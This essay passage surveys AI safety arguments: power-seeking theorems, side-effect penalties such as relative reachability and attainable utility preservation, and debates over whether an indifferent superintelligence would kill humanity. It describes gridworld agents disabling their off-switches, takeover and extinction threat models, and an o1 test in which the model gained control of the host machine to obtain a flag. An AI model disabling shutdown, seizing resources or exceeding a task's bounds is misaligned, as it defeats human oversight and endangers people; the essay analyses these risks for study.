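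Let *A* be the set containing death and let *B* contain the cherry and the apple. Suppose that for every setting that makes Pac-Man more likely to choose *A*, there are *n* ways to rearrange the setting so that he becomes more likely to choose *B*. If all the rearranged settings are different, then in every orbit

(number of settings that favour *B*) ≥ *n* × (number of settings that favour *A*)

The theorem doesn't require the settings to be utilities or the agent to be clever. In one example, the agent picks death if its setting is 1 and fruit if it is any number from 2 to 6. Swapping 1 with each of the other numbers gives *n* = 5. An agent that goes to the ghost whatever its setting isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

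The paper then considers agents trained to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game in which Ibarz's agent got stuck at the top of a ladder, with a reward that depends on which items the player holds at the end. DQN, an early learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any such reward, so changing the reward can't redirect it to the other rooms. A better algorithm might stay in the first room because the key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere. If its trainers swapped the two rewards, it would leave to get the sword.

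Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, since a method is more useful if it can train agents for many different tasks. They speculate that different rewards would give an advanced agent different internal goals, and that most of these would lead it to seek power. They say their results give no cause for concern when the AI shares human interests, when it isn't retargetable, or when people can redirect only its actions and not the final outcomes it aims at.

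This answers the objection that the theorems cover only perfect agents, but not Thorstad's objection about designers. Even if a method could train an AI to do many different things, designers still choose the reward, and counting the alternatives doesn't show that they chose badly. Thorstad also points out that the step from reward settings to internal goals is a conjecture well beyond the proofs.

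Turner later doubted that step. In May 2023, he added a note to his earlier essays saying that their narrow technical claims were correct but practically irrelevant to alignment. He thought he had confused reward with utility. In training, reward usually works as a signal for adjusting a network, and the trained network need not pursue reward or have the reward function as its goal.

Some years before, Turner had resisted a critic's related argument that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, more like a complete cheat sheet than a skill, so studying it could mislead people about real agents. Turner defended his optimal agents as a simplification to start from. He later wrote that the critic had been right and that not listening had made his work much less useful. He still thought the theorems offered some interesting insight into an AI that plans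 with goals of its own inside its model of the world.

Chess programs give some idea of how such a planner might behave. Beal and Smith studied a program that looked ahead in the usual way but scored the positions it reached at random. Even so, versions that looked further ahead consistently beat those that looked less far ahead. The best of many random scores is likely to be higher than the best of a few, so the program tended to choose moves that left it with more moves later, and having more moves available is also an advantage in ordinary chess.

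The program was far from optimal and had no sensible goal, yet it kept its options open. This supports Turner's idea for planners whose goals can give each position its own value, but it doesn't show what a planner would do if its trained goal depended on only a few features.

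## A vase and the air around it: what an objective leaves out or counts by mistake

A goal that depends on only a few features can still lead an agent to change many others. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the usual example. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward doesn't depend on the vase, the robot will probably knock it over, even if doing so saves very little time.

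The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot might also short-circuit a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every possible accident in advance. Amodei and colleagues expect such accidents to be bad on average. People have often arranged a room to suit themselves, so an unplanned change is more likely to spoil it than to improve it.

### What happens to unmentioned variables

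Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, claims more generally that if an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, optimising it will often push the others "to extreme values", and people may care about one of those. He compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for rather than what he wanted.

The word "often" matters because the agent that wanted exactly five heads turned over two coins and left the rest alone. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* makes the same point about an AI that manufactures widgets. The AI can make 10 widgets by conventional methods, 15 by efficient ones, or 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world. If it wants as many widgets as possible, it has a reason to take over, but if it wants 15, it can apparently make them by the efficient methods.

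The essay then argues that even the modest target is dangerous if production fluctuates. Let *v* be the number of widgets and suppose the AI's utility is −(*v* − 15)². Its expected utility is then

−(variance of *v*) − (average of *v* − 15)²

Efficient production makes the second term zero, but the AI can still gain by reducing the variance. It might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers, and remove anyone who could interfere.

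The strength of this reason depends on how much the number of widgets varies. If the efficient method produces 14 or 16 widgets with equal probability, the variance is 1, so perfect control of the world would gain the AI only one unit of utility. Even a small loss of utility from taking control could outweigh that gain. It would take a far larger loss to deter an AI that wants unlimited widgets.

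### When leaving something out must end badly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn Russell's remark into a theorem. Their model makes these assumptions:

- A state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, each of them a number. People's utility, *U*, rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.
- The robot's objective mentions only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*, and it rises with each of them.
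- Resources are limited. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost *C* also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a floor, a value below which it can't fall.
- All three functions are continuous, and the robot eventually gets as close as it likes to the best possible score on its objective.

If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the objective doesn't mention is at its floor in that state. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective does mention, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

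This need not be a disaster, because the floor may not be very low. A second theorem gives two conditions for unlimited harm: compactness, and a low enough floor on some unmentioned attribute. Compactness means that, for any utility level *u*, the states that have at least that much utility and satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than *u*. Given compactness, for any utility level you choose, a low enough floor guarantees that the robot eventually brings people down to that level or below. A reviewer on NeurIPS's page for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) says more simply that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad.

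Suppose a robot has ten units of a resource to split between *a* and *b*, and its objective mentions only *a*. The robot moves units from *b* to *a* until *b* has almost nothing. How much harm this does depends on people's true utility function.

| Units for *b* | True value if it is ln *a* + ln *b* | True value if it is √*a* + √*b* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.22 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.01 | 3.46 |
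| 0.001 | −4.61 | 3.19 |
| approaching 0 | falls without limit | 3.16 |

The two cases differ because of the assumption about the floor. To fit the example to the theorem, let the attributes be ln *a* and ln *b* in one case and √*a* and √*b* in the other, so that true utility is their sum. As *b* shrinks towards zero, ln *b* falls without limit, so the robot can push utility below any level. The square root falls only to 0, so in that case utility can't drop below about 3.16 as long as the robot uses all ten units.

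The two functions nevertheless rank every split of the ten units in the same order, since both increase with the product of *a* and *b*. You couldn't work out which function someone has by asking which of two splits she prefers. You would have to ask about gambles, such as whether she would accept a small risk of *b* falling to almost nothing. So two people could rank all the outcomes the same way and still disagree about whether leaving out *b* is a catastrophe.

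In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that compactness rules out every utility function with a lower limit, even though an incomplete objective can surely do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some feature the objective leaves out is currently above its floor, and any possible state with that feature at its floor would be worse than the present one. Under this condition, optimising the incomplete objective eventually leaves people worse off than when they started, though not necessarily by an unlimited amount.

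If the ten units start out divided between *a* and *b*, both utility functions satisfy this condition. But suppose *a* and *b* start with two units each, and the other six are idle. Under the square-root function, true value rises from 2.83 to 3.16, so people are better off with the robot. A robot with an incomplete objective can do some good by using idle resources.

These results describe the long run, not how soon the harm begins. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulate a content recommendation system whose true utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. When the objective included only revenue and engagement quality, true utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell. If no attribute can go below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. The optimiser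 ends with about 7.1 of each attribute in its objective and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1.

Neth notes that Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in a more realistic setting, where they trained a system on a simplified model of the reward. This suggests stopping the optimisation once things start to get worse, if people can tell when that happens and the system lets them switch it off. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting how strongly a system optimises.

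### Is a slightly wrong goal as bad?

Leaving out *b* is a large error. Carlsmith has discussed a stronger claim by Yudkowsky, that even small errors in an objective would ruin the future if a powerful enough AI optimised for it. Yudkowsky calls human value "fragile". For example, an AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill eternity with replays of one excellent experience. He also claims that if you began to alter an exact specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly.

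Carlsmith tries to reconstruct the argument behind this. Two utility functions may agree closely about familiar situations, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger range of possibilities, where the two may be unrelated. If so, an outcome's getting the highest possible score on the wrong function is no evidence of its score on the right one, and we should expect the outcome to be about as valuable as a random arrangement of matter.

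*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* makes the idea of a nearly correct goal more precise. For states of the world drawn from some distribution, researchers might be able to limit the probability that the AI's value function differs from the true one by more than a set tolerance. But a maximiser doesn't draw its states from that distribution, and it may aim for a state that the researchers would almost never have sampled.

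Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because someone would still have to show when and why the two functions diverge. He also cites a reply by the AI researcher Katja Grace, who points out that Yudkowsky's examples are quite particular ways of being slightly wrong. Each leaves out a whole ingredient of human value, as the robot's objective left out *b*, so they don't show that every small error in a goal is disastrous.

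The ten-unit example partly supports Grace's reply. Suppose true value is √*a* + √*b*, but the robot's objective is √*a* + 0.9√*b*. To maximise this objective, the robot gives 5.52 units to *a* and 4.48 to *b*. True value is then 4.466, compared with a maximum of 4.472.

Now suppose the objective is *a* + 0.9*b*. This also values *b* at nine tenths of *a*, but the robot gives all ten units to *a*, because another unit of *a* always adds more to the objective than another unit of *b*. True value drops to 3.16. The error in the weights is harmless only when the objective has diminishing returns like those of the true utility function, so the size of the error is a poor measure of how much harm it will do.

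Neither example includes options that nobody has thought of, which are a large part of Yudkowsky's worry. An AI that can build new kinds of minds can do more than choose how to split ten units.

Carlsmith also asks what the argument would imply about humans. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of perfect experiences in simulated worlds, which Yudkowsky thinks would lose almost everything of value. Two people who both want to maximise pleasure might disagree slightly about which kind is best. If every small difference were fatal under extreme optimisation, most people would be like paperclip maximisers by one another's standards. Carlsmith thinks many humans would do far better than that. If he is right, some small differences in values are tolerable, but it remains an open question whether the errors that training introduces are among them.

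### Penalising every change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot could hold every unmentioned attribute constant, a suitable objective about the remaining ones would be safe, because any gain on it would be a real gain. But the robot would need to know what the unmentioned attributes were. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting people revise the objective as the world changes. Neth objects that their version requires people to measure how much every feature matters in every state, and people who could do that would have little need for an incomplete objective.

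Another approach is to penalise change in general, so that nobody has to list the things worth protecting. The simplest version, which Amodei and colleagues call very naive, has the robot maximise

reward − β × d(s, s₀)

where *s* is the current state, *s*₀ is the initial state, *d* is some measure of the distance between them, and β is the strength of the penalty. This robot would avoid breaking the vase, but it would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything.

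It is better to compare the current state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it, so doing nothing isn't always harmless. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes how the comparison can also give the robot a reason to undo its good work. Suppose the robot earns reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the robot, the vase would have fallen off the end and smashed, so an intact vase counts as a change. Once the robot has collected its reward, it can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

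The penalty also depends on how the robot describes the world. As Amodei and colleagues point out, a spinning fan is constantly changing if the description includes the angle of its blades, but not if it includes only whether the fan is on.

Victoria Krakovna, an AI researcher who has worked on such penalties, thinks that in the real world they would mostly measure things people don't care about, such as heat, convection currents and the positions of air molecules. A one-kilogram glass vase contains roughly 3 × 10²⁵ atoms, while the air in an ordinary room contains about 10²⁷ molecules. Once the robot moves, nearly all of those molecules soon end up in different places than if it had stayed still. A penalty that counted every displaced particle equally would therefore be almost the same whether or not the vase broke.

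A coarser description that left out individual molecules would avoid this. Preventing the robot from perceiving molecules would have a similar effect. But the robot might then fail to notice that it had filled the room with an invisible poisonous gas. Somebody still has to decide which facts about the air to keep, and the penalty was supposed to make such decisions unnecessary.

Krakovna thinks a penalty could still be useful despite this, if choosing its description were easier than specifying everything people value. She raises a separate problem about effects that nobody can predict. Taking a different route to work, for example, may eventually change which people are born. If the penalty includes such effects, every action is treated as enormously disruptive, but ignoring them could give an AI a reason to do harm in ways that are hard to foresee.

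### Relative reachability

Krakovna and her colleagues developed a penalty for losing options instead of for changing things, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). A robot that moves a chair can put it back, but a robot that breaks a vase can't restore it. Let R(s; x) measure how easily the agent can get from state *s* to state *x*. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. The penalty is

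d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where *s* is the state the agent has brought about, *s*′ is the state it would be in if it had done nothing, and *N* is the number of states. In words, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states. "Stepwise" means that the comparison is with doing nothing at the latest step, not from the beginning.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a test in which a box blocks the agent's way. On the shortest route to the goal, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can never get it out. A slightly longer route leaves the box movable. If the box could otherwise occupy any of four squares, pushing it into the corner makes three quarters of the states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75. The longer route has no penalty in this simplest version, and the agent takes it if β is large enough.

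*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) compares several methods in small gridworlds. In one gridworld, a vase stood between the robot and its goal. A robot that followed only its stated objective walked over the vase, but a robot penalized for change and another penalized for making states harder to reach both went around it. In another gridworld, a toy train needed a new battery. Both penalties counted putting in the battery as a harmful side effect, although the battery was there to be used up, and in the harder version of the task both robots let the train run out of power.

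The air molecules are also a problem for this formula. Suppose the description of a room includes a vase and many specks of dust, and the robot can disturb each speck but never put it back exactly where it was. Each irreversible change then halves the number of states the robot can reach.

| Route | Irreversible changes | Share of states still reachable | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, through the vase | The vase and 3 specks | 1/16 | 0.94 |
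| Long, around the vase | 6 specks | 1/64 | 0.98 |

The robot gets a larger penalty for sparing the vase than for breaking it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* suggests that weighting each state by how much people value being able to reach it could correct this. In this example, the long route would have the smaller penalty if the states with an intact vase carried more than seven eighths of the total weight, shared equally among the arrangements of dust. But someone would have to know that the vase matters and the dust doesn't, and give the vase enough weight.

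Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. If a self-driving car would leave the road unless it steered, it gets no penalty for leaving the road, because it would also have done so by doing nothing. Following the road would be a better standard, but designers would have to find a different one for each task.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, considers which goals the agent could achieve instead of which states it could reach. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, R₁, R₂ and so on. The agent doesn't pursue these, but the method penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them. Leaving out a scaling factor, it maximises

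R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here R is the reward for the agent's actual task, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary function *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then did its best on that function. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

The vertical bars mean that gaining ability counts as much as losing it. In one of Turner's gridworlds, the agent will shut down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch. Suppose an auxiliary function gives 1 for every step the agent is running, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent can expect 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 if it does nothing and 10 if it disables the switch, and the difference of 8.1 counts against disabling it. Relative reachability gives no penalty here, because an agent that disables its off-switch loses no options.

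In the gridworld tests by Turner and his colleagues, agents with the full penalty left the switch alone, while agents penalised only for losing ability disabled it. The method worked even with randomly generated auxiliary rewards. Turner's explanation is closely related to his theorems about power. If power helps with most goals, a large gain or loss of power will change the agent's prospects on most auxiliary functions, whatever they reward.

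### Is impact about the state of the world?

Turner thinks that relative reachability and simple penalties for change start from the wrong question. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he argues that researchers should first ask why people consider some events a big deal. If someone locks you in a room or you lose your sight, very little matter has moved, but you can do far less of what you want. Rearranging distant stars would move an enormous amount of matter but might make no difference to you. On this view, an event has to change something physically to affect you, but most physical changes don't affect you, and an event's impact depends on how it changes your ability to get what you want.

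A commenter adds the example of a pile of money that someone moves from the moon to Alpha Centauri. If you couldn't have reached it in either place, you have lost nothing.

This account convincingly explains why people don't worry about air molecules, but it is harder to turn into instructions for an AI. Another commenter points out that to work out its impact on people, an AI would need a detailed understanding of what they value and how they divide up the world. If developers could give it that understanding, they would already have solved much of the problem that impact penalties were meant to avoid. Someone replied that slightly wrong auxiliary goals might do much less harm than a slightly wrong goal that the AI maximises. That seems plausible, although the AI would still have a reason to look for harmful actions that the penalty missed.

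Another objection is that sensible agents don't compare complete physical states. Their internal models already leave out displaced air, so the distance between two states in such a model could be a useful measure of impact. But a model that contains only what helps the robot move boxes might leave out the vase too.

False beliefs raise another problem. Suppose a woman believes in ghosts and wants them to be happy. Should the AI protect her actual ability to make ghosts happy, or only her belief that she can? Protecting the ability may make no sense, since there are no ghosts, and protecting the belief gives the AI a reason to deceive her. Turner agrees that the AI might, for example, distract people so they don't realise they are about to drive off a cliff. He concedes that the theory isn't exact enough to use directly as an objective.

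Attainable utility preservation avoids this problem by measuring the agent's own abilities instead of other people's. Krakovna doubts that this keeps air molecules out of the penalty, because a random utility function over states of the world would mostly reward particular arrangements of them. Turner replies that in the real world, the auxiliary utility functions would depend on the agent's observations, not on the state of the world. If the agent couldn't observe individual molecules, none of these functions would be about them. But the agent also wouldn't be penalized for releasing a gas it couldn't detect, unless the release changed what it could later observe.

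Measuring the agent's abilities can also miss harm that barely affects the agent. A robot may be just as able to achieve its auxiliary goals after breaking a stranger's vase. Amodei and colleagues describe a similar problem with "empowerment", a measure of how much an agent's choices can affect its future. An agent whose only choice is whether to press a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes has just one bit of empowerment, although that choice has enormous consequences.

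Turner mainly wants to stop an AI from gaining so much power that people can no longer get what they want, which is a narrower aim than protecting every vase. Measuring the agent's own power is reasonable for that purpose, as long as the agent can't do catastrophic harm without first becoming more powerful.

### Later methods

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and her colleagues reward an agent for remaining able to carry out tasks that people might give it later. If it breaks the vase, it can't do any future task that needs the vase. On its own, this reward could also lead the agent to interfere with people, for example by stopping someone from eating food that a future task might require. The method therefore leaves out tasks that would have become impossible anyway under a default policy, such as doing nothing. The researchers prove that, in environments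 where nothing happens by chance, this removes the incentive to interfere. Designers still have to choose the default policy and the range of future tasks.

Turner and his colleagues also tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a set of larger simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent had to create or remove certain patterns and could easily destroy others in the process. With a single randomly generated auxiliary reward, it completed its tasks while causing fewer side effects. SafeLife is much more complicated than a room with a box in it, but its designers still decided what counted as a cell and which cells the agent could see.

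*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* proposes a way for a robot to learn which details matter to a person from the state of a room she has been using. If Alice has walked through the room many times and a vase in her way is still intact, she has probably been taking care not to break it. The robot can infer this without instructions from her, and without treating every speck of dust as equally important.

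The method failed when the vase stood on the robot's path but far from Alice's. She would never have gone near it, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. The robot gave the vase almost no weight and broke it on the way to its goal.

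## Human atoms: why an indifferent AI might kill everyone

A robot that places no value on a vase may break it if it is in the way. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to people and adds that an AI could use them as material. In his best-known sentence, the AI neither hates nor loves people, but they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

The sentence comes from Yudkowsky (2008), *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. A draft is dated 31 August 2006. In the passage, an AI has acquired molecular nanotechnology, which can build things atom by atom and copy itself. The AI can then rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. Yudkowsky writes that this kills everyone unless the AI chooses the new arrangement partly for its effects on living things and people.

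The sentence therefore assumes that nobody can oppose the AI. Yudkowsky defends this assumption as a safety margin. He considers a design bad if it would hurt people when the AI had magical powers, regardless of the powers the AI actually has. That is a sensible rule for engineers, but it isn't evidence that an AI will have such powers.

The AI in the sentence does care how atoms are arranged, since otherwise it would have no reason to move them. A paperclip maximiser wants as many atoms as possible to be in paperclips. But if two arrangements contain the same number of paperclips, its goal ranks them equally, even if only one of them contains a living person. In a later version that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes, Yudkowsky says that leaving you alive has an "opportunity cost", meaning that the AI gives up whatever else it could have made from you.

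### The argument in four premises

1. More matter or energy would help the AI achieve its goal.
2. The goal gives no weight to human beings.
3. By using people's bodies, or the things they need to live, the AI would gain more than it spent.
4. Nothing else prevents it, such as a lack of power, a rule against killing, or a threat or offer from somebody else.

If all four are true, the AI uses what people need and they die. Let *g* be the AI's net gain from doing this, and let *c* be the combined weight of everything that counts against it. The AI goes ahead if *g* > *c*. The second and fourth premises make *c* zero, so any gain is enough, however small. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes works in a similar way.)

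### Fuel, sunlight and a rival AI

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares 2023) gives three reasons to believe the third premise. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded.

His first reason is that plants and animals are fuel. He recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting sunlight over the same area for a day, but warns he hasn't done the calculation for years.

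A rough calculation supports him, at least on land. The world's plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, which means about 900 billion tonnes of dry matter, nearly all of it on land. That is 6 kilograms per square metre of land, which would release about 110 megajoules if it burned. A square metre of land receives about 16 megajoules of sunlight on an average day, so the plants hold about 7 days' worth. The figure falls to about 2 days if you include the oceans, and it would be well above 10 in a dense rainforest.

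But a day's sunlight on one square metre is a small amount of energy. An AI that could collect the Sun's whole output would make a different comparison.

| What the AI could use | Approximate amount | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The matter in human bodies | 400 million tonnes | Less than one part in ten trillion of the Earth's mass |
| The energy from burning all plants | 1.6 × 10²² joules | 40 millionths of a second of the Sun's output |
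| The sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts | One part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output |

Soares replies that the AI can use both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as harvesting the biosphere yields more energy than it requires.

One commenter objected that an AI has a limited number of machines at any time. People find ants annoying but don't exterminate them, because it isn't worth the effort. Similarly, a machine that could gather 5 units of energy from a forest or 50 from somewhere else would leave the forest alone. This is a good reason to expect delay. But if the AI can keep building machines, and each one gathers more energy than it took to build, the AI will eventually have a machine available to harvest the forest.

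The second reason is that the AI could kill people without touching them. It might build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, and the Earth would freeze in its shadow. Mercury alone could supply more than a kilogram of material for every square metre of a shell the size of the Earth's orbit, although some commenters doubted that there was enough.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented that climate damage from rapid industrial growth was more important than a Dyson sphere and easier to believe. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the Sun. If industry ran on nuclear fusion and doubled in size about 13 times, its waste heat would equal the absorbed sunlight, and the average temperature would rise by roughly 50°C. With a doubling every month, an AI could cause this warming in about a year,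 without wanting anyone's atoms or leaving the planet.

Soares's third reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, and the second could be a serious rival. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to watch them all forever.

This reason doesn't depend on the first premise. An AI that wanted only 32 paperclips would have no use for the Sun, but it might still kill people who could build something that would stop it. However, it could remove that threat in other ways. Commenters suggested that the AI could confiscate computer chips or destroy the technology needed to make them. The second method could still kill most people, since they depend on global supply chains. Another commenter argued that even several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with that person's body. Christiano thinks the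 threat could matter a lot to a weak AI but hardly at all to a very powerful one.

### Cows, horses and trade

One objection is that a powerful AI might spare people, just as people have not turned every cow into something more useful. Soares answers that people keep cows because they don't yet know how to make anything better from the same material. He thinks the number of cows may collapse if laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply. A commenter added that people do take cows apart, and then breed more. So an AI that kept humanity going because people were useful might still kill any particular person.

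Soares uses horses to illustrate what can happen when a better replacement becomes available. Their numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and many of those that remain are alive because some people like horses. He thinks an AI that liked people that way would spare us too, but that nobody knows how to build one.

The comparison supports the third premise by showing that usefulness can end. It doesn't support the second, because in it a powerful species kept some animals after they stopped being useful.

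A seemingly stronger reason for an AI to spare humans is that it could gain from trading with them. According to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky gives the example of two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

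But the law shows only that trading is better than not trading, and Freedonia may have other options. Trade saves it one hour. If it could save two by seizing Sylvania's land and farming it with machines, the law would give it no reason to trade. Similarly, an AI would have reason to leave people the Earth's sunlight and trade with them only if they could use it to make something worth more to the AI than whatever it could make with the same sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

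### Seventy-seven dollars

Yudkowsky wrote the essay to answer people who say that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach the Earth would give up that fraction of its energy. Yudkowsky compares this with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, which was about the same fraction of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he would pay.

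Yudkowsky's point is about spending on a goal that someone has no interest in, so it is consistent with the fact that billionaires give money away. If Arnault gave $77 each to randomly chosen causes until he had nothing left, he could pay for about 2.2 billion of them. There are far more possible causes than that, so the chance that he would pay for any particular one is small.

Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care about people, keeping them alive wouldn't require a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive would need about 800 gigawatts, or five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The size of the solar system affects what share of its resources an AI would give up to spare people, but the AI would still need a reason to spare them.

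The essay refutes this argument, because "there is plenty for everyone" is a reason to share only if an agent cares at least a little about the others.

### Would the AI always want more?

The first premise fails if an AI can fully satisfy its goal with few resources. Suppose an AI wants to prove one theorem and cares about nothing after the proof is written down. It might be dangerous before then if it expected people to interrupt it, but it would have no use for the matter and energy in a star.

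Yudkowsky expects developers to build more ambitious AIs than this. If one of OpenAI's systems escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he thinks the company would consider that system a failure and build another. He also thinks training an AI to solve harder problems makes it more persistent.

His example is a security test of an early version of o1, then OpenAI's newest model. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. The program failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model searched the network, found a way to control the computer running the test, and started a new copy of the program with a command that printed the flag.

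This is good evidence that a trained model can pursue a task in ways its developers didn't plan. It is much weaker evidence for the first premise, because the task was to get one flag, and an agent can work hard for a fixed result without wanting an unlimited amount of anything.

Yudkowsky also gives two more technical arguments. The first is about a "satisficer", an agent that accepts any result that is good enough. It might build a second AI that always wants more, since that could also produce a good enough result. But the satisficer has no special reason to choose this plan. Like the agent that wanted exactly five heads, it will probably do whatever is easiest. The danger is greatest when building the second AI is easier than doing the work itself.

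The second argument is that training might produce a goal with a hundred parts, and a single open-ended part is enough to make more energy useful. If each part independently has a 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is open-ended is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The parts of an actual AI's goal might not be independent, and nobody knows the right percentage. Still, the argument makes the first premise fairly plausible for AIs with many goals that nobody carefully limited.

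### The cost of waiting a month

Christiano accepts that an AI could gain something by killing everyone, but he puts the gain at between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. Most of the gain would come from expanding sooner, and he guesses that keeping the Earth liveable would delay the AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year.

A simple model gives a similar figure. As the universe expands, distant galaxies move permanently out of reach. Suppose an AI loses access to resources this way at a steady rate, until none are left to claim after ten billion years. A month's delay would then lose it about one part in 120 billion of those resources.

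This assumes that the AI is patient. If it values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, it loses about one part in 1,200 from a month's delay, which is 100 million times what a patient AI would lose. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt (2025) gives impatience as one reason a slight wish to keep people alive might not be enough to save them. But he points out that an impatient AI would also gain less from a slow takeover and be more willing to make a deal with people.

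Competition can also make an AI lose a lot from a short delay. Two AIs might start with equal amounts of industry, double it every month, and later divide the solar system in proportion to what they have. If one paused for a month to protect the Earth, it would get a third of the solar system instead of half, even though the two together would lose almost nothing.

Christiano therefore considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. An AI at war might grab resources from people even if it would have preferred to spare them. He also thinks weak AIs might kill many people in the course of taking over, and that some AIs might have preferences that conflict with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth into a giant data centre. He considers each of these more likely than an AI that doesn't care about people at all and kills everyone for the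 resources. He thinks the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths is closer to 50% than to 99%.

Greenblatt puts more weight on industrial growth. He roughly estimates a 25% chance that every human dies if misaligned AIs take over. Growth accounts for about 15 percentage points of this, while the takeover itself and AIs that actively want people dead account for 4 or 5 points each. His figure for growth includes cases where AIs care slightly about people but are too impatient, or too busy competing, to act on it, so it doesn't measure how often pure indifference would kill everyone.

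### What follows from complete indifference

Soares replied to Christiano that the essay only explains why an AI would kill people if it were truly indifferent to them, and he added a sentence at the top to make this clear. He has argued elsewhere that AIs are unlikely to care about people. He also expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would leave little time for a long fight over resources.

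The conditional claim holds if the AI can use more resources and has effectively complete power. Greenblatt thinks extinction is much less likely than Soares does, but he accepts the claim too. He thinks such an AI would probably kill everyone as a by-product of industrial growth.

One commenter noted that an AI with no terminal concern for people could still have instrumental reasons to keep them alive, such as scientific interest, trade, or uncertainty about how other powerful beings would react. An AI might also follow a rule against killing, of the kind Carlsmith proposes. The conclusion that an indifferent AI would kill everyone follows only if the AI has none of these reasons, or if they are too weak to outweigh what it would gain from the killing.

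The argument shows that people can't rely on an AI's lack of malice or on the size of the solar system to keep them safe, but it doesn't by itself give a probability of extinction. Because it requires only a tiny gain, it is very sensitive to the second and fourth premises. If *g* is one billionth of the AI's resources, a *c* of two billionths is enough to reverse the conclusion, so whether the AI's concern for people would really be zero matters far more than how much energy a forest contains.

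The fourth premise also requires the AI to be able to do all this. According to Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, one question the book leaves open is whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. In another review, *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier argues that their case depends on one AI suddenly becoming far more capable than everyone else. If several AIs improved gradually over years, people would have chances to notice a dangerous one and respond. Yudkowsky denies that his arguments depend on a sudden jump. The conditional claim doesn't, since it assumes the AI has won, but anyone who confidently forecasts extinction has to explain how the AI wins.

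### A philosopher's objection

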